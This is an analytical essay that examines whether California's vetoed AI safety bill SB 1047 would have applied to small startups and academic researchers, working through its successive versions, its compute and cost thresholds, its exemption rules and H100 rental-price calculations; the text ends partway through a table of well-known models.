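# Would California's SB 1047 have covered small startups and academic researchers?

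## What SB 1047 was and how to test a claim about its reach

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect. (In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a different AI safety bill by Wiener.) While the legislature was considering SB 1047, supporters and opponents disagreed about whom it would bind, especially whether small startups and academic researchers would have to comply.

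### Purpose, passage and veto

The bill dealt with a narrow class of disasters that its enrolled text, the final wording both houses passed and sent to the governor, calls "critical harms" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). These are mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) points out that other state laws on AI dealt with outputs such as misinformation or discrimination, whereas SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop their models. Coverage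 therefore depended on how a model was made and hardly at all on how it was used.

The enrolled text mentions startups once, in the opening findings, where legislators declared that the state should help make AI innovation and computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. To that end, the bill provided for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if a later budget funded it. No clause exempts startups by name or singles them out for duties.

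Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate first approved it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a legislative tracking record. After amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, by 30 to 9 in the official record. Wiener's office gave slightly different counts, reporting the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the second Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

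Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 run against the complaint that it would catch small firms. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions when a large system performed them. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Newsom found the bill too broad, but he was objecting to the range of large-model uses it covered. He did not write in the message that the bill would bind small companies. A veto message doesn't settle what a bill means, and Newsom was working only from the enrolled text, but anyone who cites his veto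 as evidence that the bill covered startups has misread it.

### What a covered developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write, follow and publish (with redactions) a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model or putting it to practical use, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have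 sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

Much of this resembled what large laboratories had already promised to do voluntarily, but it would have been a heavy burden for a company of ten people. That is why it mattered so much whom the bill covered.

### Training, compute, cost and fine-tuning

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer processes a large amount of data and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights so that the outputs improve. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with weights that contain no knowledge.

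Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, which can be counted. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as multiplying two numbers, and the total for a training run is its training compute. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) The main figure in SB 1047 is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For scale, the bill defines a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because machines run below their theoretical maximum.

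Training cost, as the bill defines it, is the price of that computing power. The developer makes a reasonable assessment of it using the average market price of renting cloud computing at the start of training. Salaries, office rent and money raised from investors do not count. The cost of a training run therefore depends on rental prices as well as the number of operations. If rental prices halve, a run with the same number of operations costs half as much. When the bill was new, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million.

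Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, such as a collection of court judgments, to make it better at a particular job. This adjusts the model's weights and usually takes a very small fraction of the original compute. Startups and university groups often work this way, and many begin with an open-weight model, one whose trained weights the developer has published for others to download and modify. People can also build a product on a model without training it at all, by paying for access and writing instructions for it.

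### The dispute

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that "the bill creates no new obligations for startups". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, replied in an August letter to Wiener that the bill "applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold". That month Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would also damage university research.

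The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a commentary two days before the veto that firmly supported Wiener's position. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the idea that SB 1047 applied directly to small businesses, startups and academics as potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. The commentary was written in late September, when the enrolled text was available, so it does not settle whether someone who made the same claim in April was wrong.

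Part of the dispute is over what counts as a "startup". Kohler uses the word for Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and says the bill would have regulated it. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Brice reported. In his February announcement, Wiener said in one place that the duties do not apply to startups that develop "less potent models", and in another that the bill creates no obligations for startups at all. Only the first statement is reliable, because the bill's triggers depend on the model and not on the company's headcount, age or revenue. A young company that trained a large enough model would have had every duty in the bill. Before testing a claim about startups, it therefore helps to specify roughly how large the company is, what kind of training it does and how much that training costs.

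### Six questions, in order

With that done, a reader can put six questions to any claim that SB 1047 would, or would not, have covered somebody.

1. Which text was in force on the date of the claim?
2. Did the developer train the model from scratch or build it on another model?
3. Does the model pass both the compute threshold and the cost floor?
4. Could a state agency have changed the answer?
5. Is the person a "developer" under the bill?
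6. Does the claim concern legal coverage or an indirect effect?

The first thing to check is the claim's date, because the bill's wording changed during 2024, and some of the changes were central to the dispute. The first versions had no cost floor, and legislators added the one for fine-tuning only after Andreessen Horowitz had sent its letter. A fair reading of one version can therefore be wrong about the next. If a claim is undated or was made after the veto, the enrolled text is the one to use, since that is what would have become law.

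SB 1047's thresholds depend on whether a model was trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Under the enrolled text, a model trained from scratch must use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to count as a covered model. For a fine-tuned model, the thresholds are 3×10^25 operations and $10 million, and they apply only if the starting model was itself covered. Both sides have blurred this distinction. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the two investment firms that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", although earlier in the letter he had acknowledged that fine-tuning with massive amounts of compute could also create obligations.

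A model is covered only if it meets both the compute threshold and the cost floor. This test can settle most claims about small companies and university laboratories, often without exact compute or cost figures, because an honest estimate will usually fall far short.

If the answer is "no" under the original thresholds, however, it might have changed later. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have reset the compute thresholds by regulation, but the dollar amounts were set in the statute and could have changed only with inflation.

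The next step is to check whether the person using the model counts as a developer. A company can use a covered model without having a developer's duties, because the California Legislature defined a developer as the person who performs the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tunes one above the set compute and cost. A hospital that buys access to a covered model, for example, is a customer. "Person" includes individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, a wording that matters for state universities. A few duties also fell on people who were not developers. Operators of computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and contractors of a covered developer could not stop their employees from reporting dangers to the authorities. A small firm might conceivably have been such an operator or contractor,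 in which case it would have had a legal duty under SB 1047, though a far lighter one than those described above.

The last question sorts claims by the evidence they need, and Li's article contains two claims that need separate tests. The first, that the bill would "hamstring academic AI research," can be true even if no professor had any duties under it. As Kohler summarizes the argument, people would hesitate to build on models that someone might have to shut down, and universities would suffer most. This effect is indirect because it depends on other people's decisions. Li also objected that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" cannot predict every possible use of their models. This is hard to understand as a complaint about SB 1047 unless those coders would have been developers under it. Brookings read it that way and counted it as an error about coverage. Showing that this second claim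 is wrong would not refute the first.

Suppose someone said in mid-September 2024 that SB 1047 would force a ten-person company to hire a safety auditor because it had trained its own model from scratch on $3 million of rented computing power. The enrolled text applies. The training cost is 3 percent of the $100 million floor, so the model is not a covered model, and it would have stayed uncovered even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold in 2027. The company is therefore not a developer, and the claim, which is about legal coverage, is false. Now suppose the speaker had said instead that the company would lose the free open-weight models it relies on because their makers would stop publishing them. That claim can't be tested against the thresholds, because it depends on what a handful of large developers would have done once the law bound them. The text of the bill is only part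 of the evidence needed to judge it.

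## Which text was in force, and whom the first versions covered

LegiScan lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the one Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 to the enrolled text of 3 September. Many of the changes concerned penalties, audits or whistleblowers and did not affect coverage. The table includes only the versions needed to determine who was a covered developer on a given date. Its first row is based on the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators renamed the bill that spring, and the other rows are based on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024).

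| Version (2024) | Compute threshold | Cost floor | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | None | The legislature; industry practice and standards bodies determined "similar" |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million | The legislature |
| 20 June | More than 10^26 FLOP; at least 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | More than $100 million; none for fine-tuning | Compute: the Frontier Model Division, from 2027. Cost: the legislature |
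| 19 and 22 August | More than 10^26 FLOP; at least 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | More than $100 million; more than $10 million for fine-tuning | Compute: the Government Operations Agency, from 2027. Cost: the legislature |
| 3 September (enrolled) | More than 10^26 FLOP; at least 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | More than $100 million; more than $10 million for fine-tuning | Compute: the Government Operations Agency, from 2027. Cost: the legislature |

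The Frontier Model Division was a new state office that would have overseen the bill. The August amendments removed it.

The California Legislature marks the changes when it prints an amended bill, so a reader can see what changed and what did not. The 3 July text marks changes to the definition of a critical harm but none to the definition of a covered model, so the covered model definition had the same wording on 20 June. The 22 August amendment renumbered the seats on a supervisory board but did not change the thresholds printed on 19 August.

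Claims made close to an amendment need care, because authors and committees often announce changes before the legislature prints them. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which entered the printed bill on 19 August. A statement on 16 August that the bill had no such floor would therefore have matched the printed text but not the announced amendments. Letters from trade groups are easier to match to a version of the bill, because they usually name the one they oppose. The heading of CalChamber (2024), a letter from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, specifies the bill "as amended March 20, 2024".

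### The performance clause

The February text covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" to such a model on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A further provision covered a model that fell short on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

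That wording left it unclear whether the standard would stay at the level of 2024 or rise as models improved. By 16 April, legislators had fixed it at the 2024 level. The bill's text of that date covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with an amount of compute "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to that of a 2024 model above 10^26 operations, "assessed using benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. This second test, the performance clause, was still in the bill when the Senate first approved it on 21 May.

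This definition did not mention money, so the clause would have applied equally to a developer who matched the 2024 standard for $1 million and one who spent $1 billion.

The performance clause mattered mainly to people who trained their own models. Most duties applied to developers of models that were not "derivatives" of other models, and the definition of a developer excluded anyone who only built applications on other people's models. Even in the February version, it posed little risk to a startup that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model.

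A company that did train from scratch risked being covered in later years, because the clause fixed a level of performance, and the compute needed to reach a given level tends to fall as developers find better training methods. If, for illustration, each year's improvements cut the necessary compute to a third, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.2×10^24 in 2028. A training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would then cost about $1.2 million, even if the price of renting computers stayed the same, and any developer who could afford that could train a covered model. Under a plain threshold of 10^26 operations, cheaper computers would still let more companies train a covered model, but better training methods would not.

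The clause can also be read more narrowly, because it referred to the performance one could expect from a given amount of compute, not the performance the model achieved. A developer whose small model did surprisingly well, perhaps because of unusually good data, could have argued that nobody had reason to expect it. But that argument would have stopped working once other developers had copied the method, because a reasonable person would then have expected the same result from the same amount of compute.

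### Two inexpensive models under the old and new definitions

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much turned on the version. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million hours of processor time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The run used about 3×10^24 operations. (Whether California could have enforced its law against a company in China is a separate problem.)

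DeepSeek-V3 was not a covered model under the 5 June text, and no plausible correction to the figures would make it one. A model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor, and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 3 percent of the first and 5.6 percent of the second. If the true rental price had been ten times higher, the cost would still have been $56 million, well below the $100 million floor.

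Under the February text the answer is much harder. The model falls short of the compute threshold by the same wide margin, so coverage depends on whether its performance was "similar" to that of a 10^26 model. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3 had therefore matched models that were probably well below the threshold, but the bill required performance similar to that of a larger model, which nobody had yet trained as far as the committee knew.

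DeepSeek-V3 probably fell short of the February definition, but a cautious lawyer could not have promised that. There was no actual model to compare it with, and the bill left the meaning of "similar" to industry practice and to standards that hardly existed. A company that spent $5.6 million on training would have had to decide whether its model met the definition before training began, because the duties applied from then.

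A nonprofit could have faced the same difficulty a year later. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Its main training run covered about 6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × (32×10^9) × (6×10^12), or about 1.2×10^24 operations. At DeepSeek-V3's price per operation, the run would cost a little over $2 million. These figures are about 1 percent of the June compute threshold and 2 percent of the cost floor.

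The institute could have disputed whether the performance clause covered Olmo 3 Think 32B. The model scores far above GPT-4o on competition mathematics but worse on tests of broad factual knowledge, so it is unclear whether it has "similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The clause referred to "general performance", which favors the institute, but it did not specify the benchmarks or how to weigh a large lead on one against a shortfall on another. The standard would also have stayed fixed at the 2024 level while the institute's next models improved.

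### What critics wrote that spring

Ten business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Software and Information Industry Association, criticized the performance clause in the 30 April text in a letter of 8 May (SIIA, 2024). They objected that there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". They also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and complained that the bill equated size with risk, so it would miss small but malicious models and burden capable but responsible ones.

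The DeepSeek-V3 example supports the complaint about uncertainty. But the coalition objected in its May letter on behalf of business in general. It did not claim that the clause would cover startups, and the word does not appear in the letter. The signatories assumed that training a covered model took "significant resources", so that a penalty of 10 percent of development costs might come to many millions of dollars. People who cite the letter as an early warning about small companies are reading a later argument into it, although the bill's text supported that argument better than the coalition seems to have noticed.

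### Would the limited duty exemption have released small developers?

In response to the worry about cheap models, defenders of the bill said they expected the leading laboratories to be far ahead by the time a small company could match the best performance of 2024. They argued that the developer of a model well behind the frontier could claim a limited duty exemption. This exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could show that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, meaning the ability to help cause disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

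In February, the bill required every developer of a covered model to determine, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". On 16 April, legislators renamed this determination the limited duty exemption and made it optional. The business coalition called the change a "distinction without a difference", which was nearly right on the substance. To qualify, a developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, and a developer who could not do so had the same duties as before.

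To claim the exemption before training, a developer had to compare the planned model with an existing one. Under the 16 April text, the planned model had to perform worse than the existing model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be either a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had an exemption. The developer then had to certify the basis for the claim to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

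So being behind the frontier was not enough. If a small company's model was covered only because of the performance clause, its expected performance was by definition similar to or better than that of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Noncovered models were those below that level, so the company could hardly show that its model would do worse than one of them on every benchmark. The comparison with noncovered models was useful mainly to a developer who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model that turned out to be mediocre.

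In practice, a small company would have needed another developer to obtain an exemption first for a stronger model. That might well have happened. The Assembly committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless. If a leading laboratory had tested and certified such a model, weaker models could have qualified for exemption too. But if the laboratories could not rule out hazardous capabilities at that level, a small company would have had no exempt model to cite, however far behind the frontier it was. The bill also did not require the Frontier Model Division to publish a list of exempt models, so a startup might not have known that a suitable one existed.

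An exempt model would still have been a covered model, so an exemption would not have removed every obligation. The developer would have had to file the certification and, if it sold access to the model, publish a uniform price schedule. These duties were light compared with a full safety protocol, but even a company of ten people would have had to know that the law imposed them.

The Chamber of Commerce made a broader objection, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. It argued that developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could not know what the model could do until they had trained and tested it. The Chamber said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

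The objection is right that a developer could not test a model before training it, which is why the bill relied on comparison with other models at that stage. But its conclusion is wrong, because developers did not need an exemption to train. A developer without one had to put the bill's safeguards in place first, and could then train the model, test it, and claim the exemption if the results justified it. The Chamber had signed the May letter, which described this arrangement correctly and objected to making developers without an exemption comply with the full requirements.

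The catch-22 was therefore mostly rhetoric for a large laboratory, but it pointed to a real cost for a small company. A developer that could not find a suitable model for comparison would have had to build the whole compliance program before seeking relief, and by then it would have spent much of the money. The bill protected a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. That made claiming an exemption less risky, but it did not help a company with no grounds for claiming one.

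The bill's defenders are therefore only partly right. The exemption might have freed many small developers from the heavier duties, but only if stronger developers had obtained exemptions first.

### How "or" became "and"

On 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote, legislators amended the bill in a way that made most of this argument unnecessary. Until then, a model was covered if it met either the compute threshold or the performance clause. The amendment deleted the performance clause and added a cost condition, so a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million.

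Before the amendment, a model was covered if it met the compute threshold *or* had the expected performance. Afterward, it was covered only if it met the compute threshold *and* exceeded the cost floor. For models trained from scratch, the amendment only narrowed the definition. It removed models that performed well with compute below the threshold, and models that met the threshold but cost $100 million or less. DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 Think 32B belong to the first group.

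The change also reversed the effect of falling costs. Under the performance clause, progress made it cheaper to train a covered model, so the bill would have reached smaller developers over time. With a cost floor, a run of 10^26 operations drops out of the definition once its price falls to $100 million. Critics objected at once. The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, complains that one company could face regulation "in perpetuity" for a model while a competitor that trained a similar one more cheaply six months later escaped it. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it is evidence against the claim that the bill covered startups, because the competitor that trains later and spends less is exempt.

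The R Street letter is about the version of the bill in print between 5 and 20 June, although it is undated and uses the bill's February title. It describes both the limited duty exemption and the $100 million floor, and only that version had both. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which opens with the same words, dates from June. The R Street letter is therefore not evidence about the performance clause, which had already been removed. It also misdescribes the exemption as a requirement to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model. The exemption was optional, and the 5 June text had lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty.

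The committee's amendments, which entered the bill on 20 June, abolished the exemption. The staff found it confusing to ask developers to judge a model before it existed, and cited the Chamber's objection with approval. They also saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as inherently risky and then exempting some of them altogether. The change left large developers without an exemption, but it hardly affected small developers, because the $100 million floor had already excluded them.

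Between February and early June, the bill's text supported the claim that SB 1047 could cover a small startup in the years ahead well, provided the startup trained its own models. The bill had no cost floor, its performance standard stayed at 2024 levels, and its exemption depended on other companies. The claim was weaker for 2024 itself, when even the leading laboratories' models were well below 10^26 operations and few startups could have matched a larger model. It was wrong about startups in general, since most of them fine-tuned or simply used models that others had trained.

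Wiener's side had also overstated its case. His office estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, but that figure was irrelevant to the performance clause, which could have applied to a far cheaper run. His office also promised in February that startups would face no new obligations. The bill's definition did not match that promise until 5 June, and even then the promise held only for startups whose training runs stayed below the new limits. Anyone who cited the performance clause after that date was describing an earlier version of the bill.

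## How to test a model trained from scratch: 10^26 operations and $100 million

Under the enrolled text of SB 1047, a model trained from scratch is covered only if its training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer makes a reasonable estimate of that cost from the average price of renting cloud computing when training begins.

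### What each phrase means

A developer could not have avoided the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic, because the bill counted "integer or floating-point" operations.

Cost means the market price of the computing time, whatever the developer paid. A company that owns its chips or gets free cloud credits from an investor has to value the computing time at what it would have cost to rent. Even a small startup would therefore exceed the $100 million threshold if it trained a model on donated computing time worth $120 million. A large developer could not avoid the threshold by negotiating a discount.

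A rise in rental prices halfway through a six-month run does not make the model covered. The rule for operations is less clear. Some duties applied before training began, so a developer had to forecast its compute use, but the definition does not specify what happens if a developer plans for 9×10^25 operations and then decides to continue past 10^26.

The developer assesses the cost itself and doesn't need state approval. The definition doesn't specify a price index or averaging method, so a developer close to $100 million could choose among several defensible figures. If it chose an indefensible figure, the Attorney General could argue in court that the model had been covered all along.

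The $100 million threshold would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, it would have been $103 million in 2026 and about $116 million in 2030.

### Midha's questions about what counts

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the dollar figure was little help because nobody had defined the cost of training. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm posted on 19 June 2024, he asked whether the cost included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. He said these questions had no clear answers.

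The bill in print that day answered most of them. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the June wording, which put the $100 million condition on "the cost of that quantity of computing power". The enrolled text has the same structure. The table applies it to Midha's list and adds one item he did not mention.

| Item | Does it count toward $100 million? |
|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | No. Only computing power counts. |
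| Buying or licensing data | No, for the same reason. |
| Human feedback | Wages for the people who rate a model's answers do not count. The computing power used to train the model on their ratings probably does. |
| Earlier training runs | Yes, if the final model continues from them. Unclear if the developer abandoned them. |
| Someone else's base model | If the base model is covered, separate thresholds apply, and they count only the fine-tuning. |
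| Computing power used to generate training data or train a "teacher" model | Unclear. |

Midha was right about earlier runs. The more natural reading excludes an abandoned run, because the clause concerns the computing power used to train a particular model, and an abandoned run trained a different one. But developers often train several versions and keep the best, and a regulator could argue that training the discarded versions was part of making the one they kept.

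No agreed accounting standard settled this. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting everything a developer spends on a model's development, including discarded branches, because a narrower count would let developers move work into exempt categories. The only published guidelines they knew of, from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, recommend leaving discarded branches out, and SB 1047 adopted neither rule.

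Teacher models raise the same difficulty. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can make the new model look very cheap. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost leaves out the model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. They are right that this understates the cost of the whole project, but the reported run used only about 3 percent of the compute threshold. The missing work would have to use more than thirty times as much compute as that run before the model could be covered.

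That comparison helps with any of these gaps. A developer can divide each limit by the figure for its run and ask whether the disputed items could plausibly make up the difference. If a company spends $3 million on its final run, the costs it left out would have to total another $97 million to reach the limit. Only developers already spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power for one model would really have needed an accountant to settle the question, although Midha predicted that defining these costs would place a massive burden on startups and academics.

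Casper and colleagues also recommend that exceeding either limit be enough to trigger regulation. They point out that a developer can trade one against the other, for example by paying people to write training data, which costs money but uses no compute. Under SB 1047 a model had to exceed both limits, so a developer just above 10^26 operations had a reason to keep its assessed cost low. But buying human-written data would not have affected that cost, because only compute counted. For a given number of operations, the assessed cost depended only on the price per operation.

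### Converting operations into dollars

The usual unit for this calculation is an hour on one H100, a Nvidia chip that was the standard choice for large training runs in 2024. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14 useful operations per second. The rest follows:

- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds
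- 2.5×10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 an hour = about $139 million

Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of about $1.44 per GPU-hour, this would cost $100 million.

Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, got a figure half as large. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also assumed $2 an hour and 40 percent efficiency, but he assumed that the developer would train with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise, and an H100 can process them twice as fast. The run then takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, and the price at which it would cost $100 million doubles to $2.88 an hour. For the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, he estimated $119 million. (The figures sometimes appear as $70 million and $110 million, as they do in thezvi's post, but the second should be higher.)

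Clark then multiplied his H100 figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which raised it from about $69 million to $104 million. By this estimate, SB 1047 would have covered a model whose successful run took just over 10^26 operations only if the cost of the failed work counted toward the $100 million threshold.

### What an H100 cost to rent, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, renting an H100 mostly cost more than $2 an hour. Cheah's *$2 H100s* reports that small slices of time sold for $1 to $2 an hour by August, while large clusters were expected to cost $2.90 or more. The higher price is the better guide because nobody can train a model of 10^26 operations on a small slice. However, the bill did not specify which part of the market to average.

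Later prices come from several sources that measure different things. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) cites an index by the firm Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report, gives prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed rentals with advertised prices. The last two columns of the table multiply each price by the chip-hours calculated above.

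| Date and measure | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024, several providers (Cheah) | $2.85 | $198 million | $99 million |
| September 2024, index (Crosley) | $3.06 | $213 million | $106 million |
| June 2025, index (Crosley) | $2.36 | $164 million | $82 million |
| October 2025, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million | $59 million |
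| March 2026, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million | $82 million |
| September 2026, Ornn (정) | $3.28 | $228 million | $114 million |
| October 2026, completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million | $95 million |
| October 2026, median advertised price (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million | $123 million |

With 16-bit training, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million in every row, even at the low point of October 2025. With 8-bit training, the cost moves above and below $100 million as prices change. Ornn's price rose from $2.69 in early August 2026 to $3.28 a month later, so a run that cost $93 million and was exempt in August would have cost $114 million and been covered in September. The two October figures show that the choice of average can matter as much as the date.

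List prices vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At those rates, a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would cost between $103 million and $485 million. A fair average would fall between those extremes, but a developer near the $100 million threshold would have had room to argue over the average price.

Many people in 2024 expected prices to keep falling. thezvi thought the cost of 10^26 operations would probably drop below $100 million that year. The cost was already close to that with 8-bit training, but with 16-bit training it had still not fallen that far by October 2026, because demand for AI computing grew faster than supply and pushed prices back up. That trend may be reversing, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess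 of supply in late 2026.

### Which limit decides the matter as prices fall

When 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, any model trained from scratch that exceeds the compute threshold also exceeds the cost floor, so the cost floor makes no difference. When they cost less, a model is covered only if its developer spends more than $100 million, which means using more than 10^26 operations.

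If 10^26 operations cost $100 million or more at market prices, a model would have needed 10^26 operations to be covered. If they cost less, it would have needed 10^26 times the ratio of $100 million to that cost. At $59 million, the 8-bit figure for October 2025, that is about 1.7×10^26 operations. If the cost fell to $25 million, it would be 4×10^26. Below $100 million, each halving of the price doubles the compute required, and the yearly inflation adjustment raises it a little further.

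Midha predicted that a fixed threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the technology giants. The first of his two reasons was that more efficient methods would let models trained with far fewer operations match the abilities of a 10^26 model. That was a good argument against the performance clause, but legislators had removed that clause two weeks before Andreessen Horowitz posted the interview.

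Midha's second reason was that computing would get cheaper, so more companies could afford 10^26 operations. This is correct for a compute threshold on its own, but the bill already had a $100 million cost floor when he spoke. A startup that could buy 10^26 operations for $5 million would be far below that floor. When the interviewer asked about the floor, Midha replied that it had the same fundamental flaw as the compute threshold, because both regulated models instead of misuse. That is an objection to the bill's whole approach, and it gives no reason to think the floor would cover small developers.

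The interviewer also suggested that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s was powerful enough for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. The bill's threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model, but this comparison treats it as a speed. A G4 performed a few billion operations per second, so it would have needed hundreds of millions of years to reach 10^26. The mistake probably arose because the interview introduces the threshold as a number of operations "per second".

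### Applying the test to well-known models

Few developers publish the compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, does this from a model's size and training data, from the number of chips and the length of the run, or, when it lacks those figures, from test scores. The table uses Epoch's estimates. The cost column assumes that every model was trained in 16-bit on H100s at $2 an hour, so the costs can be compared but aren't what each company spent. Training in 8-bit would cost half as much.

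| Model and developer | Estimated operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Covered under the enrolled text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | $29 million | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8×10^25 | $53 million | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | 3.4×10^25 | $47 million | No |
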